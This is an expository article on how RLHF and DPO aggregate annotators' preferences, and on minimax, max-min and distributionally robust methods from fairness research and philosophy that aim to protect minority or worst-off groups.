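# Algorithmic fairness and robust optimization as sources of preference learning that protects minorities

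## Training on average preferences and who loses by it

Companies train language models partly on human judgments. Annotators compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Annotators often disagree, but the standard methods combine their judgments into a single target close to the average. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that instead aim to make the model do as well as it can for the annotator group it serves worst. An annotator group is a set of annotators who share preferences or a demographic trait. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to raise the lowest reward of any group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave groups with high losses more weight during training. Both methods modify procedures already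 in general use.

### How the standard methods learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of web text (see Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents the three steps used for InstructGPT as the typical pipeline.

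The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Next comes the reward model, a model that gives each response a number meant to predict how much people like it. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model connects such comparisons to rewards. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

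$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons carry no information about anyone's absolute level of satisfaction, which becomes awkward once a method has to compare the rewards of two groups. Writing $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, developers fit the reward model by minimizing

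$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\, \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the same as choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers treat it as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and use reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}.$$

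The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

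The same paper showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that relation for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy, and the rescaling factor cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting into the reward-model loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

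$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Developers minimize the DPO loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Training on each comparison makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the change is larger when the current policy misranks the pair more badly. Like RLHF, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry assumption of one reward function for everybody, so pooling people's preferences has the same consequences in both methods.

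### What one reward model makes of several groups

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes fitting one reward model to pooled judgments as still standard. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. The formulas above contain no variable for who made a comparison. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and because of cost, a single labeler judged most comparisons, so the dataset often did not record that another labeler would have chosen differently.

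Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$. In the pooled data $y_1$ then wins with frequency

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The reward-model loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, the model's target is therefore the mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Those weights follow from whom the company hired and how many comparisons each person completed, without anyone having to decide on them.

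Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the data and prefers one answer with probability 0.9, while a minority supplies the other 20% and prefers that answer with probability 0.1. The pooled frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reward model that fits this frequency scores the majority's answer about 1.05 higher than the alternative. The difference would be 2.2 with the majority's data alone and -2.2 with the minority's. The minority's data therefore shifts the reward toward the minority's view, but this may have very little effect on the trained policy, which depends on $e^{r/\beta}$. If both answers start out equally likely, the policy gives the majority's answer 74% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but the odds in favor of that answer rise to about 35,000 to one when $\beta = 0.1$.

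Chakraborty and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment with movie reviews. The majority cared only about positive sentiment, and the minority only about conciseness. Standard RLHF produced a model that wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness, although a review can be both positive and concise. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a single reward must leave some such gap. The groups in that experiment were artificial, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied real annotators and found that reward models separate two answers about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's label. The softer reward in the calculation above may therefore not appear in practice.

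With three or more answers, one set of rewards generally cannot reproduce every pairwise frequency in a mixture. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others, rather than by how much good they do on average. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 each from seeing the information and 20% gain 1 each. Showing it raises the average by 0.12, but users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out.

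The "average preference" in standard training is therefore an average of choices, which counts a mild dislike the same as an urgent need. A better algorithm cannot fully fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of this kind do not always determine which answer has the higher average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user and measure what real users lose when a model optimizes for that user. When each user supplies one comparison and choices follow utilities closely, every method falls short of the best average utility by a large factor in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, that factor is at least about twice the smallest that any method can guarantee, and with a limit on the KL divergence it can grow exponentially as choices follow utilities more closely.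 The method alone therefore does not justify the usual defense of training on pooled data, that it at least serves people well on average.

### Three answers for two groups

A developer who knew everyone's utilities would still have to choose what to maximize. Suppose a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% rate three possible answers to one prompt, on a scale comparable across the two groups.

| Answer | Worth to the majority (80%) | Worth to the minority (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest group value |
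|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A developer who maximizes the weighted average chooses A. Pooled comparisons also favor A. If annotators always pick the answer that is worth more to them, A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 80% of those with C. A developer with a max-min objective, which makes the lowest group reward as high as possible, chooses C. Compared with A, each member of the majority loses 0.4 and each member of the minority gains 0.6, so the weighted average falls by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2.

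A policy can also randomize. Choosing A half the time and B half the time gives each group 0.5, which is less than C gives them, and no mixture of the three gives the worse-off group more than C does. If C were worth only 0.4 to each group, the even mix of A and B would be better for both.

Which option has the highest average depends on the group sizes. If the majority shrinks to 55%, A averages 0.55 and maximizing the average also switches to C. The max-min rule chooses C whatever the group sizes, because it doesn't take them into account.

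The conflict exists only because both groups receive the same answer. A model that could tell the groups apart would give A to one and B to the other, and everyone would get 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make this point with two equally common types of user whose utilities for two responses are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any fixed mixture of the responses averages one half, while a policy that sees each user's type averages 1. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) treats aggregation itself as the mistake. But personalization requires information about the user, and some outputs affect people other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues raised the second problem in 2022, noting that models tailored to one group might still affect the broader society. They also suggested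 that developers might want to give more weight to labelers from a minority when a text disproportionately affects that minority, but they did not say how much more. Liu and colleagues still list the choice between an average, a subgroup's utility, a personalized utility and a robust aggregate as the central statistical challenge in learning from annotators who differ.

### Minority groups and worst-off groups

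A method for the worst-off group is not necessarily a method for minorities, although the minority is the group that loses under A in the table, and both 2024 papers illustrate their methods with similar cases. A minority group here is one that supplies a small share of the preference data. The worst-off group is the one with the lowest reward, or the highest loss, under the current model. If the model gave answer B, the worst-off group would be the 80%. Training can therefore change which group is worst off, but the minority stays the same unless the dataset changes.

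A small group that likes what the majority likes is not harmed by pooling. A large group can have the highest loss because its preferences are hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues name this difficulty, along with imbalanced data, as a source of gaps between groups. A high loss also may not mean that the model serves a group poorly. If the members of a group split evenly on every comparison, no model can get their average loss below 0.69, but the loss can be as low as 0.33 for a group that splits nine to one. A method that prioritizes the group with the highest loss will focus on the evenly divided group, no matter how well the model already serves it.

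Small numbers cause a separate problem because the developer knows less about the group. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, for their own method, the error bound for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of its members in the sample, so a group with a quarter as many members in the sample has about twice the bound.

A group's share of the data can also differ greatly from its share of the people who use a model. Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labeler groups predicted the choices of the remaining fifth almost as well as those of the labelers in the training set (69.6% accuracy against 72.4%). But OpenAI had selected these labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how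 well the models would predict the choices of people who were screened out. A group with no annotators has no measured reward or loss, so no calculation can identify it as the worst off.

MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, both from 2024, direct training at the worst-off group, which is expected to benefit minorities. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues credit the egalitarian rule of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In Group Robust Preference Optimization, Ramesh and colleagues refer to distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for the least favorable data in a stated range. The objective may also have come from earlier work in two other fields. Fairness researchers had developed criteria for comparing error rates across groups, and safety researchers had asked how one AI system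 should serve many people.

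## Group fairness: from equal error rates to the smallest worst error

Research on algorithmic fairness began with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who gets bail and whose scan needs a second look. A classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome for each person, and researchers compare its results across groups that differ in a trait such as race or sex. Most early criteria required some rate to be equal in every group. Later methods minimize the highest error in any group, and the preference-learning methods of 2024 do something similar for groups of annotators.

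### Equal rates and the conflicts between them

Write $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if a loan applicant would repay), $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could meet this condition by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. If the groups repay at different rates, the condition also rules out a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

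$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

In lending, equalized odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that applicants who would default also have the same chance in both groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, covers only those who would repay. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

Many systems produce a score $S$ instead of a decision. Calibration within groups requires that the score mean the same thing for everyone:

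$$\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=s\qquad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } a.$$

These criteria came into conflict over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an identity that holds in any group:

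$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, $p$ was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 60% and FNR 35% in both groups, FPR would have to be about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

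In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even approximate versions of the conditions require the data to come close to one of those cases. The theorems rule out combinations of criteria for any algorithm, but a developer can still equalize error rates by giving up calibration. Minimax fairness is motivated by a different problem, which arises even when equal error rates are the only goal.

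### How equality can make a group worse off

A requirement of equal errors fixes the difference between groups and leaves the level open. Suppose a developer can choose among three models.

| Model | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Gap | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A developer who requires equal error rates must choose E, which is worse than D for group 1 and no better for group 2. A developer who minimizes the largest error chooses F, which is better than E for both groups. A developer who minimizes the average error chooses D if group 1 contains more than half of the people.

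Real developers can end up with something like E because some groups are harder to predict than others. Part of any model's error is noise that no amount of data removes. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) explains that if this noise differs between groups, a developer can make errors exactly equal only by predicting worse than necessary for at least one group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate another route with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it misses a larger share of their cancers. The developer can start by moving uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can still close it by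 moving uncertain white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients and no Black patient is better off, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down.

Levelling down happens because the usual way to choose a fair model is to find the most accurate one that satisfies the equality constraint. Changing a prediction loses little accuracy when the classifier was unsure of it, so the most accurate way to equalize recall is often to change uncertain predictions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. That alone does not prove levelling down, because some of the advantaged group's loss may have been necessary for the other group's gain. Developers often cannot tell whether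 levelling down has occurred, because they usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall but lowered average recall for every group.

### Minimizing the largest error

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed minimax group fairness for classifiers, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, gave algorithms with guarantees. If $\mathcal H$ is the set of models a developer can train and $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ in group $k$, the developer looks for

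$$h^*\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{k}\ \epsilon_k(h).$$

$h^*$ is preferable to an equal-error model because no group has a higher error under it. If a model in $\mathcal H$ has the same error $g$ in every group, its largest error is $g$, so the largest error of $h^*$ is at most $g$. Diana and colleagues add that one can build the best equal-error model by starting from a minimax model and deliberately adding errors for every group whose error is below the maximum.

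The comparison covers only equal-error models, and group 1 in the table does better under D than under the minimax choice, F. The minimax rule alone also doesn't exclude levelling down. If F were unavailable, D and E would tie, because both have a largest error of 0.20. Martinez and colleagues therefore consider only Pareto-optimal models, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines as those where one group can't do better without another doing worse. Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the model with the lowest average error.

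The two ideals sometimes lead to the same result. When a Pareto-optimal model has equal errors across groups, it is also a minimax model. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives conditions under which equal opportunity and max-min fairness divide a scarce resource in the same way. When the share of people who qualify differs between groups, the divisions differ, and equal opportunity gives more of the resource to the group in which a larger share qualifies.

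To find a minimax model, Diana and colleagues set up a game between a "learner" and a "regulator". The regulator gives each group a weight $\lambda_k$, which starts at the group's share of the data. In each round the learner fits the model $h_t$ with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then raises the weights of groups with high errors:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k\, e^{\eta_t\,\epsilon_k(h_t)},$$

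where $\eta_t$ is a step size. The final predictor picks one of the models from all rounds at random. With $K$ groups, its largest expected error is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after $\ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds. For eight groups and a tolerance of 0.01, that means about 10,400 rounds, each with a newly fitted model. The guarantee also assumes that the learner solves every weighted problem exactly, which is possible for linear regression but not in general for classification. The method of Martinez and colleagues also alternates between fitting and reweighting, and moves weight toward groups whose error is at or above the best worst-group error found so far. Neither method needs to know a person's group when the finished model makes a prediction.

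A formula from Martinez and colleagues shows how reweighting affects predictions when groups of annotators disagree. If every group judges the same cases, and $\mu_a$ is the weight on group $a$, the best model predicts $\sum_a \mu_a\, p(y\mid x,a)$. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns the same mixture, but with each group's share of the data as its weight. In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority with opposite preferences, the pooled prediction of 0.74 gives the majority an average log loss of 0.41 and the minority 1.24. The minimax solution weights the groups equally and predicts 0.5, which gives each group a loss of 0.69, and the reward model then scores both answers the same. The minority's loss nearly halves, but reweighting has not produced an answer that either group likes, so a lower worst-group prediction loss is not the same as a better response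 for the worst-off group.

### What the experiments found

Martinez and colleagues report their largest improvement on MIMIC-III, a set of records from intensive care patients. They predicted from clinical notes whether a patient would die. They divided the patients by age, ethnicity and outcome into eight groups, which ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the patients.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
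|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Minimax, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Sampling the groups equally achieved about nine tenths of the improvement in the worst group. Equalizing accuracy after minimax training narrowed the gap between groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but it lowered average accuracy and did not help the worst group. The groups were defined partly by whether the patient died, because ordinary training performed poorly on patients who died. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect better prediction of a rare outcome rather than better treatment of a demographic group. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income, the groups were combinations of sex and ethnicity. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with ordinary logistic regression and 80.9% with a minimax neural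 network, a difference smaller than the variation between data splits.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error training on the COMPAS data, with defendants grouped by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under minimax training and from 0.38 to 0.39 under equal-error training, so equalizing errors made every group worse off. They measured these errors on the training data, so the results are better evidence of how the optimization behaves than of how the models would perform on new defendants. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

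Minimax training on false positives alone has a trivial solution, because a model that never predicts reoffending has none. Diana and colleagues therefore also minimize overall error subject to a cap $\gamma$ on every group's error rate. On the COMPAS data, overall error was 0.44 with a cap of zero on false positives and 0.39 with a cap of 0.05. The cap can also limit how much minimax training raises overall error, because accepting a slightly higher worst-group error sometimes makes overall error much lower.

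### The second-worst group

With three or more groups, many models can have the same largest error. For example, two models with group errors of (0.20, 0.18, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.10, 0.09) are equally good by the minimax rule. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends the minimax rule beyond the worst-off group. Under lexicographic fairness, a developer first minimizes the largest error, then minimizes the second-largest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on. In this example, the developer would choose the second model.

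The rule is very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose one classifier has group errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0), another has (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5), where α is tiny, and the developer may mix them at random. Only the first classifier minimizes the largest error exactly, so the rule selects it. But if the developer overestimates the minimum by α, an even mix becomes acceptable, with errors of (0.5 + α, 0.25, 0.25). This halves the second-largest error but raises the smallest from 0 to 0.25. Because developers always estimate errors from limited data, Diana and colleagues replaced the exact rule with an approximate definition that tolerates small estimation errors. To make the problem tractable, they limit the sums of group errors instead of each ranked error.

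### Rawls, Sen and Harsanyi

Philosophers and economists had debated the same rule for decades, applied to welfare instead of error. John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires a society to arrange economic inequalities so that they benefit its least advantaged members as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the principle applies to "income, wealth, powers and prerogatives", and a separate principle protects basic liberties. Rawls argued for the difference principle by imagining an original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He also gave a lexical version, which has the same structure as lexicographic fairness. As Shenoy and Martin describe it, society first maximizes the welfare of the worst-off, then that of the second worst-off,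 and so on up to the best-off.

Sen (1974) compared maximin with utilitarianism for dividing a fixed income among people who each gain less from each further unit. The utilitarian rule maximizes total welfare, while maximin maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose two people share 100 units. One gets welfare $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ units, and the other, who has a disability, gets half as much welfare from the same income. The utilitarian rule gives the disabled person 20 units, and maximin gives that person 80. The utilitarian division violates Sen's "weak equity axiom", which requires more income for a person who would be worse off at every equal level of income. Gilardone traces this axiom to the difference principle.

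In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen derived the lexicographic rule from axioms about ordinal comparisons, which show who is worse off but not by how much. A utilitarian needs to know the size of gains and losses but not the levels they start from. Error rates provide both levels and differences, but pairwise preferences provide no levels, so a developer who wants to raise the lowest group reward must assume where each group's scale begins.

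The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. He held that people in the original position should instead maximize expected utility, which for someone with an equal chance of being anybody means maximizing average welfare. He also objected that maximin discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fairly wealthy, healthy or talented. A strict minimax rule for error rates has a similar problem, because it prefers errors of 0.29 for one group and 0.299 for another to errors of 0.01 and 0.300, even if the first group contains nearly everyone.

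A year before Harsanyi's article, Rawls (1974) wrote in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later said that the rule alone could not justify the difference principle. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the two disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. On this reading, Rawls's framework expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. Philosophers still dispute what people in the original position would choose. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends the difference principle against Johan Gustafsson, arguing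 that his models wrongly extend individual rationality to collective choices. None of these arguments makes the trade in the numerical example look better. A developer can avoid that trade by accepting a cap slightly above the minimum, but then the worst-off group no longer has absolute priority.

### Whether accuracy is the kind of good Rawls meant

Income and wealth are useful to people with very different plans, and a society's main institutions determine who gets them. A classifier's accuracy for a group is a narrower good, and its value depends on which errors the classifier makes, so two groups with equal accuracy can suffer very different harms. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a false match in police face recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, while a missed match in a system that monitors visa holders can make someone appear to have broken the rules.

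The group with the highest error may not be disadvantaged in any wider sense. In the Adult data, Martinez and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression was 92.3% accurate for women and 80.5% accurate for men, so minimax training favors men. But Mittelstadt and colleagues found that an unconstrained classifier on the same data gives women far fewer positive decisions, so women are the disadvantaged group if the concern is who receives those decisions.

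Theories of distributive justice usually concern scarce goods. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe accuracy in cancer screening as non-rivalrous, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. But when a single model must serve several groups and cannot fit each one perfectly, improving accuracy for one group can reduce it for another. The conflict is stronger when two annotator groups want different answers to the same prompt. Rawls's difference principle resembles minimax fairness in form, but he defended it for the basic institutions of a society, so a developer who applies it to a loss function needs separate reasons.

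### Levelling down and minimum standards

Philosophers raised levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself and that nothing else matters for justice. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have adopted this view "by default" because they measure only gaps between groups. They accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an entrenched advantage in competition for scarce places. It can also be a protest, as in Benton County, Oregon. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages there, the county suspended all marriage licenses until the courts settled the state's law, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Developers who enforce equal error rates rarely give such reasons.

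As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require a rate such as recall to reach a stated minimum for every group. Lowering one group's rate therefore doesn't help a developer meet the constraint. On the Adult data, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to match the rate for men without changing the latter, but this reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. The approach resembles the cap that Diana and colleagues place on each group's error. Someone has to choose the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to discuss that choice openly for each use.

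*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. But if the baseline is the result of ordinary training, it also rules out model F in the table above, which raises group 1's error from 0.05 to 0.10 to lower group 2's from 0.20 to 0.15. This trade is not levelling down, because group 2 benefits. Minimax and max-min methods allow such trades and set no limit on how much the better-off group may lose. They also require training data that records each person's group, and researchers without such records turned to distributionally robust optimization.

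## Distributionally robust optimization enters fairness research, 2018–2019

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to train a model when the data it will be used on is not known exactly. The developer specifies a set of possible distributions and minimizes the loss under the worst of them. Operations researchers developed the idea for decisions such as how much stock to order. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at Stanford University used it to protect small groups of users, at first in data without group labels. Group DRO, a version for labeled groups, minimizes the largest group loss and works with large neural networks.

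### Planning for the worst distribution

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) studied optimization problems in which the planner does not know the data exactly. In the robust version, the planner chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possible data. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) treats problems in which the unknown quantities are probabilities, and its examples include a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand.

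Suppose a newsvendor buys papers for $1, sells them for $2 and cannot return unsold copies. Demand is 100 papers on a good day and 50 on a bad one. An order of 50 always earns $50, while an order of 100 earns $100 on a good day and nothing on a bad one. If 60% of past days were good, the larger order earned $60 on average. But if the sales record is short, the true share of good days could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. At 45%, the larger order would average only $45, so a robust vendor orders 50.

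For a model with parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$ on an example $z$, the DRO objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ contains the distributions the developer wants to protect against. If it contains only the training distribution, the objective is the ordinary average loss. Ben-Tal and colleagues included all distributions within a chosen distance of the estimated probabilities, using measures such as chi-squared distance, and showed that such sets arise naturally as confidence sets for unknown probabilities.

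A confidence set can shrink as data accumulate, but a set meant to protect minorities has to stay large because a group that supplies 5% of the data still supplies 5% when the dataset is ten times bigger. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) pointed out that models with strong average performance often do worse on minority groups that are scarce in the data, and used DRO to make performance more uniform.

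### When badly served users leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) brought DRO into fairness research and presented it as an instance of Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. They began with speech recognizers, which can be accurate overall and still make many errors on minority accents. They called this combination of low average loss and high loss in a small group "representation disparity". Online services often don't know which group each user belongs to, so the method could not rely on group labels.

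Disparity can also grow over time. People who get poor results may stop using a system, and the company then retrains it on data from those who stayed. Let $\lambda_k$ be the expected number of users in group $k$, $\mathcal R_k$ the group's average loss, $\nu(\mathcal R_k)$ the fraction of its users who stay, and $b_k$ the number of new users each round. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k .$$

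In one of their examples, one group of users wants the number −1, another wants 1, and the system gives everyone the same number $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the number they want. When the groups are equal in size, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where every user has a loss of 1. If a group with average loss $\mathcal R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\mathcal R}$ of its users each round, both groups keep 37%, and new arrivals make up the difference.

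If one group's share rises by chance to 51%, ordinary training moves $\theta$ by 0.02 toward that group, which lowers its loss to 0.96 and raises the other group's to 1.04. The larger group then keeps slightly more of its users, and its share in the next round is 51.1%. Near the even split, any lead grows by about 10% per round, and the system ends up giving one group exactly what it wants. Hashimoto and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a general condition. An even split is unstable if the sensitivity of the groups' losses to their shares exceeds a threshold that depends on how users react. Here the sensitivity is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4. With absolute instead of squared distance, ordinary training jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has any lead, and no retention function can prevent this.

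The fair answer of 0 is equally far from what each group wants, and 63% of users leave every round. If the system answered 1, it would keep everyone in one group and about 2% of the other, or 51% of its current users instead of 37%. A company that cares only about retention would therefore have a reason to abandon one of the groups.

In another example, the groups' interests conflict less. The two groups are equal in size, and one linear classifier is accurate for both, but the best classifier for either group does no better than chance on the other. In simulations with ordinary training, random fluctuations were enough to start a decline, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

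### A bound that needs no group labels

Hashimoto and colleagues took as their uncertainty set a chi-square ball around the data distribution $P$, which contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}-1\right)^{2}\right]\le r .$$

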